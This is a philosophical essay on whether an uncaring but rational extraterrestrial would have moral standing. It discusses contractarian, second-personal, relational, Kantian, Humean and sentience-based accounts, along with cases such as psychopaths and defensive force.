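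Gauthier's bargain doesn't require sympathy, because he assumes that the parties take no interest in one another's interests. The extraterrestrial would therefore fit his theory very well. If it could trade with us, and honest trade benefited both sides, we and it would each have a reason to respect the other.

Contractarians exclude beings with nothing to offer us and no power to hurt us. In *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagined a species of rational creatures living among us who were too weak in body and mind ever to make us feel their resentment. He thought that "the laws of humanity" would require us to treat them gently, but that justice would not restrain us and they could have no rights or property. They would lack rights only because they were weak, even if they were very kind and had every reason to respect us.

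A stranded extraterrestrial that posed no threat would be in much the same position. Gentleness would rule out killing it for fun. But if dissecting it might cure a human disease, our sympathy for the patients would count in favour of the dissection, and the extraterrestrial would have no right that counted against it.

Suppose Hume's creatures invented a powerful weapon. We would have an excellent reason to be more careful, but it is hard to believe that killing one of them would wrong it the day after the invention but not the day before. Gauthier accepted that his theory had consequences of this kind. He put animals, the unborn and people with severe congenital disabilities outside any morality based on mutual benefit.

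A bargain could also include everyone on unequal terms. James Buchanan suggested in *The Limits of Liberty* (1975) that the strong might let the weak keep a little more than they need to survive, in return for their work, and that both sides might prefer this to fighting. Gauthier answers with a story about masters who offer to put away their whips if their slaves keep serving them voluntarily. Both sides seem to gain, since whipping is a burden for the masters and painful for the slaves. But once the whips are gone, the former slaves see no reason to keep serving. Gauthier concludes that people have reason to keep a bargain only if it didn't start from coercion.

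That works if the masters can't easily pick up their whips again. If they can, the servants still have a reason to obey, and the unequal bargain may last. Contractarianism therefore doesn't guarantee equal standing even among humans. It is also an awkward theory for a defender of the argument from variation, because it would give more protection to a powerful extraterrestrial that cared about no one than to a helpless one that loved us.

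### Whether one must be able to answer to others

Stephen Darwall gives a different reason for linking what we owe others with what they owe us. In *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), he imagines someone standing on your foot. You could point out that you are in pain and that this person is well placed to end it, which is the sort of reason anyone has to reduce pain. Or you could demand that he move his foot because he has no right to keep it there. Darwall thinks that moral obligation involves demands like this, and that a demand makes sense only if the other person can recognise your authority to make it and hold himself to it.

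If the extraterrestrial can't do that, then on Darwall's view it has no moral obligations, and it would be pointless to blame it for standing on your foot. If you stand on its foot, it can tell you to move, but perhaps it means this only as a threat, like a guard dog's growl, because it has no idea of an authority that you both ought to recognise.

Even so, someone else could make the demand on the extraterrestrial's behalf. A two-year-old who inherits a house can't understand trespass or sue over it, but a guardian can sue for her. Darwall allows that trustees might make moral claims for beings that can't make their own. The extraterrestrial could then have claims even if it couldn't press them or release us from them. We would still need to know why it deserves a trustee when a rock doesn't. Darwall's account of obligation doesn't settle that, so an argument for or against the extraterrestrial's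 standing needs another basis.

T. M. Scanlon's theory goes further. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he argues that an act is wrong if any set of principles that permitted it could reasonably be rejected by somebody. He holds that we can wrong at least any being of a kind that normally has "judgment-sensitive attitudes", such as beliefs and intentions, which respond to the being's own assessment of reasons. The extraterrestrial easily qualifies. Being killed for research would end all its plans, so it would have a strong reason to reject a principle that let us do this.

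The difficulty is that Scanlon asks what people could reasonably reject if they were looking for principles that others could accept too, and the extraterrestrial isn't looking for them. Scanlon also says that acting morally appeals to us partly because it lets us live with others on terms of mutual recognition, which we can't do with a being that recognises nobody.

But we can ask what the extraterrestrial would have reason to object to if it were looking for shared principles, just as a mediator can work out a fair settlement for someone who refuses to come to the meeting. Scanlon thinks our basic reason for justifying ourselves to rational beings is that we should respect their ability to assess reasons and live by them. If he is right, the ability to assess reasons is enough for the extraterrestrial to be owed respect, even if it never uses that ability to consider us, although Scanlon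 would say that it then misses reasons it really has.

### Thompson's puzzle about wronging someone

Michael Thompson's *What is it to Wrong Someone?* raises a deeper worry about whether we could wrong a being from another planet. It starts from the difference between doing wrong and wronging someone. If you kill Sylvia because she is just ahead of you on the waiting list for law school, you break a moral rule and also wrong Sylvia in particular. But if you lie in reply to an unfairly intrusive question, you may have done something shameful without wronging the person who asked.

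Law has a similar distinction. When Sylvia sues you, the case is between the two of you, and if she wins, you owe her something. In a criminal case, the verdict is about you alone. Criminal law can protect Sylvia, but also rare birds and old buildings, which have no rights against anyone.

Thompson argues that relations between a wrongdoer and a victim can exist only within a group whose members typically understand them from both sides. In chess, for example, each player knows what they may do to the other. An individual needn't understand much, and Thompson thinks we can wrong even the dullest infant in many ways. But the infant must belong to a kind whose members tend to develop this understanding, and the match between those members' thoughts mustn't be a coincidence.

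Thompson's example is two peoples on opposite sides of the Alps, the Lombards and the Schlombards. By coincidence, they have developed exactly the same language and laws without any contact. A Lombard and a Schlombard meet in the mountains, go through the ceremony that seals a contract in both places, and shake hands. Thompson says they haven't made a contract, because no single law binds them both. The Lombard thinks he has a claim under Lombard law, and the Schlombard thinks he has a duty under Schlombard law.

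A rule that protects outsiders doesn't solve the problem. Suppose God commands the Hebrews not to kill any reasonable creature. The commandment would protect a visiting Martian whether or not the Martian knew of it. Thompson thinks the Martian would then be like a protected bird. Killing the Martian would break the law, but it wouldn't violate a right that the Martian has against the killer.

So what group do we belong to when we think that we mustn't wrong Sylvia? Thompson considers three answers.

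The first is Hume's view that justice is a social practice, like private law or chess. On this view, people who share the practice can wrong one another, and we treat outsiders well only out of kindness. But someone might then, with the deepest sympathy, kill several stubborn outsiders to bring the benefits of the practice to more of their neighbours. Thompson finds this intolerable, since we think each of those outsiders has as good a claim not to be murdered as we do.

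The second answer, which comes from Aristotle, is that we share a form of life. Humans naturally develop a sense of what they owe one another, much as they develop hands, though many things can go wrong with either. On this view, when Stalin had the blind wandering minstrels of Ukraine shot, he wronged them because he and they were human, whatever the laws and customs of the time. Thompson thinks the view has trouble explaining how we know such things, because we don't learn about justice the way we learn about the liver, by studying humans. The view also leaves out the Martians, and an Aristotelian can reply only that virtues other than justice may protect them when we first meet, and that our intuitions about science fiction are less secure than our judgement of Stalin.

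The third answer is Kant's, that we share reason with every rational being. This would include Martians, but Thompson thinks it requires a demanding metaphysics. If Martians and humans evolved separately, it seems to be an accident that both came to have thoughts about justice, as it was with the contract in the Alps. To make it more than an accident, Kant has to suppose that a single law of reason is at work in every creature that can reason about what to do. If we met reasoners who had no sense of justice, we would have to conclude that something was suppressing it. Thompson says his only objection to this is "a mild naturalism". But he thinks modern Kantians can't keep Kant's conclusion without his metaphysics.

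He leaves the puzzle unsolved. In *Relational Wrongs and the Demands of Justice*, Stroud also finds it unclear what grounds we have for saying that an act wrongs someone and isn't simply wrong.

Thompson's argument is the best support for the reciprocity premise, but it supports only a much weaker form of it. On this argument, we could wrong the extraterrestrial only if its kind tended to share our understanding of what we owe one another, whether or not it had a reason to respect us. A species of gentle and scrupulous Martians would fail this test on the Aristotelian view, as would a species of uncaring planners, but a callous human would pass.

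The argument is also weaker for morality than for law. People on two planets can independently discover that seven is a prime number, and they discover the same fact. Likewise, if killing a rational being wrongs it whether or not anyone has noticed, then humans and Martians who notice this have noticed the same fact. Thompson denies that a system of rights can exist, as a lake does, before anyone refers to it. This is clearly true of contracts and chess, but a moral realist would ask why it should be true of killing.

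### Psychopaths as members of the moral community

Philosophers writing about responsibility discuss a human case similar to the extraterrestrial. When they ask whether we can blame psychopaths, they mostly discuss an idealised psychopath, who reasons well in general but can't see another person's pain as a reason not to cause it. Real psychopaths, by contrast, may plan badly.

*Psychopaths and Symmetry* (Talbert 2021) describes three views of psychopaths, of which Gary Watson's is the middle one. He thinks psychopaths can be cruel, since they reflect on what they do and some of them endorse the pain they cause. In that sense their actions are really theirs. But holding someone accountable means making moral demands on him, and Watson thinks psychopaths lack the capacity for "moral reciprocity or mutual recognition" that would make such demands intelligible. So on his view it doesn't make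 sense to resent them as we resent other people.

Scanlon, Angela Smith and Talbert think we can resent a psychopath for being cruel. When he hurts us to get what he wants, he shows that he thinks our pain is no reason to stop, and we can object to that even if he has no moral concepts.

Dana Nelkin thinks that psychopaths aren't even cruel. She uses Watson's example of Psychlops, a creature that can judge only whether things are tasty and how to get them. If it eats you, it fails to respect you, but it is too simple to hold you in contempt. Watson thinks that psychopaths are different because they live among us as colleagues and relatives and can set themselves against our aims. Nelkin doubts that this is enough to make them cruel. She imagines a psychopath who enjoys seeing other people have fun. She argues that he isn't kind, since he does nothing for their sake, and that by the same reasoning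 the usual psychopath isn't cruel. Talbert replies that we might still feel something like gratitude to the first and something like resentment towards the second.

David Shoemaker uses the term "marginal agents" for several kinds of people at the edges of the moral community, who seem open to some of the ways we hold people responsible but not others (Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, *Responsibility from the Margins*). He argues that psychopaths' emotional deficits make them insensitive to moral reasons, and so not criminally responsible. Finlay (2011), in *The Selves and the Shoemaker*, objects that each stage of this argument is ambiguous. For instance, being "insensitive" to a reason can mean being unable to recognise it, or recognising it without being moved by it. Finlay thinks the argument either switches between such meanings or conflicts with the evidence about psychopaths.

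These philosophers disagree about whether we can blame psychopaths, but they don't treat the answer as settling whether we may kill psychopaths or experiment on them. Stephen Morse, for example, thinks the law should excuse severe psychopaths from blame but still let the state detain dangerous ones. An excuse normally protects the person who has it. When a court spares a defendant punishment because he couldn't understand what he was doing, nobody thinks this makes it permissible to kill him or experiment on him.

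This is strong evidence against the reciprocity premise as applied to individuals, because an idealised psychopath may be unable to respect us and we still owe it to him not to kill him. It is weaker evidence that rational agency is what protects him, because he is also human and can suffer. Someone who accepts Thompson's Aristotelian answer could say that the psychopath belongs to a kind whose members normally understand justice, whereas the extraterrestrial may not.

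That reply has a strange consequence. Suppose two uncaring extraterrestrials have the same thoughts, feelings and plans, and would lose the same future if killed. One is a rare exception in a considerate species, while the other is typical of its own. The reply implies that only the first would be wronged by being killed.

### Standing and liability to defensive force

People may find it easier to deny the extraterrestrial standing because they imagine it attacking. Harman thought we would want to resist his beings from space if they tried to hurt us, and surely we would be entitled to. But the right to fight back doesn't show that an attacker has no standing. Most people think you may kill a man who comes at you with an axe if that is the only way to save yourself. In the usual terms, he is liable to defensive force, meaning that using it wouldn't wrong him.

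Liability has limits that make sense only if the attacker still matters. We may not kill the man with the axe if we could just as easily lock the door, if he is only threatening to dent our car, or once he has dropped the axe and given up. We don't owe a flood this restraint, and can divert or dam it however we like so long as nobody gets hurt.

Philosophers disagree about what makes an attacker liable. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that you may kill even an innocent attacker, such as someone who has been drugged without knowing it, because he would otherwise violate your right not to be killed. Jeff McMahan thinks that an attacker is liable only if he is morally responsible for the threat. If the extraterrestrial has no reason to spare us and can't be morally responsible for attacking us, then on McMahan's view it may be less liable than a callous human who did the same thing. We might still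 be justified in defending ourselves on other grounds. But the extraterrestrial's lack of a reason to spare us would count in its favour, contrary to what the reciprocity premise suggests.

Orson Scott Card's novels about Ender Wiggin show how easily people confuse the two questions. In the first, humans wipe out the only other intelligent species they know of, because of a misunderstanding and an aggressive military policy. The Blog of the APA's *Moral Status and Moral Agency in Science Fiction* describes a ranking of strangers from the sequel, *Speaker for the Dead*. In this ranking, both aliens with whom no conversation is possible and beasts that are an immediate threat fall outside the community, though neither are classed as mere things. A character in the book adds that accepting an alien species as fellow people shows that we have matured, not that they have. That may be a fair comment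 on human beings, but if our acceptance gave the aliens their standing, the humans who wiped out the first species would have made no moral mistake, and the books treat what they did as a terrible one.

Experiments suggest that ordinary judgements of moral standing depend partly on danger. *Cruel nature* (Piazza, Landy and Goodwin, 2014) reports four studies of how people judge the standing of non-human animals. Earlier research had concentrated on how intelligent people think an animal is and whether they think it can feel pleasure and pain. These studies also considered whether the animal has a harmful or benevolent disposition. People gave less standing to harmful animals, and this effect was independent of how intelligent or capable of feeling they thought the animals were. The animal's disposition mattered more than its power to act on it. Piazza and colleagues traced the effect mainly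 to concern for human welfare.

That last finding is a reason not to treat these judgements as evidence about what we owe to harmful creatures. If people rank a snake below a rabbit because snakes are bad for humans, their ranking reflects human interests. The danger a snake poses to us doesn't make its pain any less painful. Protecting people can justify avoiding snakes, or killing one that is about to bite, but that is a separate question from how much the snake's pain matters. Similarly, a jury may feel less sorry for a rude victim than for a polite one, but we don't conclude that robbing rude people is less wrong.

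The studies also used animals and compared harmful dispositions with benevolent ones. The extraterrestrial is a rational agent that is indifferent to us, so the results don't directly show how people would judge it. But people who hear that a very intelligent being doesn't care about anyone may well come to see it as dangerous. If they then feel that killing it would be less serious, they may be reacting to a threat that the original example ruled out.

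## Whether different standards of rationality imply different standing

An agent can be owed respect without having any reason to respect us, but it might still lack full standing because it is rational by a different standard. Suppose step 3 of the argument from variation is true, so that the uncaring extraterrestrial is fully rational and has no reason to care about anyone. A defender of the argument still has to explain why a different standard of rationality implies a different standing. They could say that "rational" means something else when we apply it to the extraterrestrial, that the extraterrestrial is less rational than we are, or that standing depends on who is doing the valuing.

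### Whether "rational" names one property

Perhaps "rational" means one thing when applied to humans and another when applied to the extraterrestrial, as "strong" does when applied to a weightlifter and to coffee. If so, calling the extraterrestrial rational would not show that it has the property that gives humans full standing.

Different standards don't always involve different abilities. Drivers keep left in London and right in Paris, but driving takes much the same skill in both cities. Rational agents might likewise use the same general capacity to follow different norms, and that capacity might be what gives them moral standing.

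Korsgaard (2004), in *Fellow Creatures*, calls Kant's version of this capacity "normative self-government". A puppy that has met a porcupine learns to avoid porcupines, but only a rational animal can ask whether it should avoid them. Korsgaard thinks this question leads to the moral law, but an agent that reached a different answer would still have the capacity to ask it.

An agent with an unfamiliar psychology may still have this kind of capacity. In *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?*, Arneson (1999) imagines creatures on a distant planet who work out what is best and almost always do it. Their desires fit their judgement so well that they never wish they had different ones, as a smoker might wish he didn't want to smoke. Harry Frankfurt thought that a being must have a view about which of its desires should move it to be a person. Arneson is inclined to give these creatures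 the full rights of persons anyway, though he would want to know more about them.

Most differences between rational agents, such as differences in attitudes to risk or memory size, leave the general capacity in place. Differences in basic norms are harder to judge. The creature that grows less confident of another sunrise each time the sun rises has the capacity if it can ask whether past sunrises count against future ones, even if it always answers yes. If it could never raise the question, its rule would be more like the puppy's habit. So two agents with very different norms can share the capacity, as long as each can examine its own norms. The extraterrestrial finds flaws in arguments and asks what it has reason to do, so it seems to have the capacity.

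One could object that this describes the human capacity too broadly, because ours includes an ability to recognise what we owe one another. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, argues that people who act justly only out of self-interest can be angry but can't feel resentment, because resentment presupposes principles of justice that they don't accept. He says that if one egoist deceives another, neither has a ground for complaint. He concludes that someone without a sense of justice lacks part of what we mean by "humanity".

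But Rawls is explaining why we should accept having a sense of justice, not who has standing. His example also involves two egoists. If an honest woman cheats an egoist out of his savings, he may feel only anger, but she has broken principles she accepts. It is hard to see why his inability to resent this would mean she hasn't wronged him.

We can also describe the capacity so broadly that it no longer seems important. Arneson imagines a being that sets itself a goal only three times in its life, once a decade, and each time the goal is to have lunch. It can set ends, but few people would give it the standing of a human being. He thinks what matters is the ability to choose sensible ends at a reasonable pace and to respond well to complicated considerations. The extraterrestrial can do this, at least in its own affairs. But some agents do it much better than others, so we need to know whether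 they have higher standing.

### Whether more rationality means higher standing

If humans matter more than chimpanzees because humans reason better, it seems people who reason well should matter more than people who reason badly. Arneson calls this the "Singer Problem", after Peter Singer, who used it to challenge the special standing of humans. In *Rationality, Equal Status and Egalitarianism*, Christiano sets it out as three claims that can't all be true: the status of persons depends on the degree to which they have certain traits, persons have those traits to different degrees, and all persons have equal status.

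Rawls's solution was to base equality on a range property. Some points inside a circle are nearer the centre than others, but all of them are equally inside it. In the same way, some people have a better sense of justice than others, but everyone who has the two moral powers to some minimum degree is equally a moral person.

Arneson agrees that Rawls chose relevant traits, but he finds it arbitrary to give equal standing to everyone who has them above some threshold. Suppose someone believed that tall people matter more than short ones, but gave everyone over six feet the same standing. We would want to know why height stopped mattering at six feet. Rawls doesn't say where his own threshold is. He could allow a wide band of doubtful cases between persons and non-persons, so that no tiny difference would separate the two. That still wouldn't explain why the difference between a barely reasonable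 person and a very wise one shouldn't affect their standing.

A Kantian might look for something that everyone has equally, such as the ability to do what one believes is right. Arneson replies that this is easier for some people than for others, partly because of their genes and upbringing. He thinks even the ability to try probably varies.

Some thresholds have an explanation. A rope that reaches a man at the bottom of a well can save him, and another ten metres of rope wouldn't help, because the rope only has to reach him. A defender of equal standing needs a similar account of what rationality has to do, to explain why having more of it doesn't raise an agent's standing.

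Christiano comes close to providing one. He too finds Rawls's threshold unexplained, and says that a real threshold needs a large change at that point and only negligible differences beyond it. He finds the large change in beings that can understand values as values. They can question and revise the norms by which they form beliefs, act and organise their societies. Since such a being can run its own life by principles it understands, it is fitting that others shouldn't use it merely for their own purposes. We can apply this principle without knowing who reasons better, because people who run their lives well have no more right to run them than people who do it badly.

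Comparing people's rational capacities becomes an issue again when their interests conflict. Christiano worries that if a lifeboat has room for only one of two people, the better reasoner might have a stronger claim to stay. He considers treating differences above the threshold either as modest differences in status or as differences in talent. He tests these views on the case of two people listening to a Beethoven quartet. Both love the music and have had the same education, but one hears far more in it because he has a greater rational capacity. If a drug could help the other hear more, it seems we should give it to him, perhaps even as a matter of fairness.

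That makes sense if the worse listener lacks a talent, but less sense if he has a lower status, because status is supposed to tell us how to treat people as they are and doesn't give us a reason to raise it. So Christiano leans towards the talent view. But if we could transfer some of the better listener's capacity to the worse one, equality would seem to favour doing so, and Christiano finds himself resisting that.

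Christiano also has to explain why we might owe the drug to the listener but wouldn't owe a chimpanzee the power of reason. He answers that giving reason to a chimpanzee would replace it with a new kind of being, and so wouldn't benefit the chimpanzee. He admits that this depends on some difficult metaphysics.

McMahan (2021), in *Suffering and Moral Status*, gives a reason to doubt that moral status rises sharply at a threshold. Each of us once had a simpler mind than a normal adult dog, and our minds developed by tiny steps, as our ancestors' did over millions of years. It is hard to believe that anyone went from a low status to the full status of a person within a week. But McMahan recognises that if status rises smoothly with mental capacity, people aren't equal, and he doesn't try to solve that problem here.

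Even if the degree view were correct, a defender of the argument from variation would have trouble using it. To say that the extraterrestrial is less rational than we are, we need a scale that covers both of us, but step 3 says that different standards apply. Arneson similarly argues that if we can't compare animals' intellectual abilities with ours, we can call ours different but not superior.

One could compare only the abilities we share with the extraterrestrial, such as weighing evidence and making plans, though it might be much better at these than we are. If standing rose with these abilities, a creature that excelled at them but cared about no one would matter more than a kind human being.

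### Agents more rational than humans

Many people have thought that God and the angels have a higher moral standing than humans, although the phrase "full moral standing" suggests that nothing could have more. Christiano thinks that they would presumably have a higher status because of their vastly greater rational capacities. He takes this as a reason to doubt that a single threshold determines moral standing, since there may be another above it.

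In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, Eric Schwitzgebel compares full standing to the top mark on a fuel gauge and considers how a being might go beyond it. It might have far more of something that already matters, such as rationality or the capacity for joy. But we don't usually think that more rational people deserve more consideration, or that people with intense feelings matter more than calm ones. Perhaps everyone above the threshold for full standing has the same standing. A superhuman reasoner would then have the same standing as we do, unless it were so much more rational that it was a different kind of being.

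Alternatively, it might have a capacity that we can't imagine. A sea turtle can feel pain but can't consider ethical norms, and it doesn't know what it is missing. Schwitzgebel suggests that we might be missing something too. People who think that only one capacity matters can deny this, but those who think that several matter have no clear reason to believe that humans have them all.

He also discusses future AI systems that would be hard to count. If one could split into a hundred copies and later merge again, it isn't obvious whether we should give it the consideration due to one person or to a hundred. It might have more standing than a human for some purposes and not for others.

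Christiano's principle gives us some reason to doubt that having more of the same capacity brings higher standing. A far cleverer being might run its life much better than we run ours, but our lives would still be ours to run. The principle doesn't rule out an unknown capacity that matters in some other way. If a being had one, we might have to save it before a human in an emergency, as we would save a human before a frog.

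Nothing in the description of the extraterrestrial suggests that it has such a capacity. Its unfamiliar view of what counts as a reason isn't evidence of an unfamiliar mental capacity.

### Whether standing depends on who is doing the valuing

On Street's view, what an agent has reason to do depends on what it already values. A being has standing if there are reasons to treat it in certain ways for its own sake, and on her view every reason is some particular agent's reason. So to decide whether the extraterrestrial has standing, we have to ask which agents have a reason to respect it.

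Many humans probably do, since they value the lives of creatures that will never care about them. They can also have this reason for the extraterrestrial's sake. A grandfather's reason to go to his granddaughter's school play may depend on his love for her, but he goes for her sake and not for the sake of his love.

The extraterrestrial, however, may have no reason to respect us. It would then have standing from our point of view, but we would have none from its. If it came from a planet of similar creatures, they might have no standing from one another's points of view, though all of them could have it from ours.

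This is a real difference in standing, but it doesn't support the argument from variation, because a being's standing here depends on the values of whoever is considering it, not on the standard by which the being is rational. Someone who values every creature with plans will count E.T. alongside humans, while someone who values only humans will exclude him, however kind he is and however much he reasons like us.

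Even so, shared standing would mean less than Kant intended. He argued in the *Groundwork* that each of us necessarily thinks of our own existence as an end in itself, and that every other rational being does so on the same rational ground. Korsgaard explains that he pictured rational beings as citizens of a "Kingdom of Ends" who make its moral laws together. Each citizen would have a reason to respect all the others, whereas a follower of Street can say only that many humans have a reason to respect every rational agent. On that view, moral laws would protect the extraterrestrial without giving it any reason to obey them. The same might be true of a human who valued nobody else.

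Christiano thinks standing has to come from a worth that doesn't depend on anyone's point of view. Morality sometimes demands great sacrifices, and he doesn't see how we could justify these unless the beings we make them for have great worth. He denies that we owe others something simply because they have a point of view. A blackmailer may be very good at seeing things from his victim's point of view, and seeing the world as a racist does gives us no reason to promote the racist's hatred.

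A Humean can reply that parents make enormous sacrifices for their children without first asking whether the children have this kind of worth. That seems right, but it explains only the sacrifices of people who already care. The Humean may be able to stop someone who doesn't care, but may have no reason to offer him.

Tying value to points of view need not lead to Street's conclusion. Korsgaard (2022), in *Précis of fellow creatures*, holds that whatever is important must be important to someone, and infers that we have no plausible point of view from which to rank humans above other animals. Sebo (2019) explains that she has also extended her earlier argument to hold that valuing anything commits an agent to valuing all sentient beings, not only rational ones, as ends. If that disputed argument works, the extraterrestrial is committed to respecting us.

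For a realist, the extraterrestrial is missing a fact, like the driver who sees no reason to turn the wheel. We and the extraterrestrial have the same reason not to kill each other, and each of us has moral standing whether or not the other recognizes it.

Suppose a human has to decide whether to dissect the extraterrestrial for research. The realist and a Humean who values its life can agree that they each have a reason to leave it alone, but they disagree about whether a scientist who cares only about his research has one too.

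### Grounds of standing other than rationality

The argument from variation is much less threatening if rationality isn't the only thing that can give a being full standing. Pluralists about standing think that any one of several grounds is sufficient, so an extraterrestrial could still have full standing on another ground if one were in doubt.

Korsgaard goes further and separates standing from rationality. She thinks rationality makes us moral agents because it lets us examine our principles and change what we do. But Kant also thought we could have duties only to a being whose will could bind us, and that only rational beings have such a will. Korsgaard replies that a law can protect beings who had no part in making it, just as a country's law against assault protects tourists who can't vote there.

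To show that moral laws do protect animals, she returns to Kant's claim that we think of ourselves as ends. When we treat our own aims as worth pursuing, we see ourselves both as able to make laws for ourselves and others and as creatures whose good is worth pursuing. The second thought depends only on the fact that things can be good or bad for us, which is just as true of a dog. So if things can go well or badly for the extraterrestrial from its own conscious point of view, it has standing, whatever norms it reasons by. This holds even if the extraterrestrial doesn't accept the argument, because the argument concerns what we owe it.

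Singer reaches a similar conclusion without relying on Kant. In Nautilus, he rejects an intelligence test for extraterrestrials because human infants would fail it. He thinks the existence of another centre of consciousness is enough to place moral demands on us.

It may be hard to tell whether the extraterrestrial is conscious. We recognise pain in other animals partly because they have nervous systems like ours and share our ancestors. Our last common ancestor with the octopus was a worm-like creature that lived 600 million years ago, and we would presumably share no ancestor with a visitor from another planet. Singer suggests that we look at how the extraterrestrial behaves and give it the benefit of the doubt, but give its apparent suffering less weight to reflect our uncertainty. If we thought there was a one in three chance that it could suffer, we might give its apparent suffering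 a third of the usual weight.

But sentience may not give the extraterrestrial all the protection humans have. McMahan distinguishes between reasons that come from the badness of suffering and reasons to respect an individual because of what it is. He imagines a woman who wants to go on living even though she understands that the rest of her life will contain much more bad than good. Killing her painlessly would wrong her, though it might not harm her.

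McMahan uses numbers to show how the two kinds of reason might combine. In his example, we can prevent either a person's suffering, which is 90 units bad, or the suffering of a very simple creature, which is 100 units bad. The creature has no memories or desires, and McMahan thinks it matters only because its experiences do. If respect for the person doubles the strength of our reason to help her, that reason has a strength of 180, compared with 100 for the creature.

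For McMahan, a person is any individual with enough psychological capacity, including some self-consciousness and rationality, but not necessarily sympathy. An extraterrestrial that made plans for its own future would probably qualify. If it could also suffer, we would have reason to treat it well both because it was a person and because it could suffer, and the argument from variation would cast doubt only on the first reason.

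### An agent that neither feels nor cares

The original example left open whether the extraterrestrial feels anything. Suppose it feels neither pleasure nor pain. If it isn't conscious, it has no standing on Singer's view. If it is conscious, it is the kind of being that he says we mustn't harm, but it isn't clear what would harm it.

Korsgaard's view is harder to apply. She thinks that a creature's good is functioning well, not pleasure, and that pleasure is partly a way of perceiving what is good. A conscious agent that kept itself alive and in working order might therefore have a good even if it felt no pleasure. But she also thinks that feeling pleasure on the right occasions is an essential part of functioning well, and the standing she argues for belongs to sentient beings, so it is uncertain whether she would include such an agent.

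If the extraterrestrial is not sentient, the pluralist has to rely on its rational agency. It is like Artemis, who governs herself and feels nothing, except that it may overlook reasons she would see. If the ability to govern oneself is enough for standing, the extraterrestrial probably has it. But if someone denies that this ability is enough, or says that the human version of it includes recognising what we owe to others, we can no longer reply by appealing to the extraterrestrial's suffering.

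We could treat this doubt as Singer treats doubts about sentience, and give some weight to the possibility that killing the extraterrestrial would wrong it. It is hard to say how much weight. But if the extraterrestrial threatened no one, even a modest chance of wronging it would be a good reason not to kill it out of curiosity.
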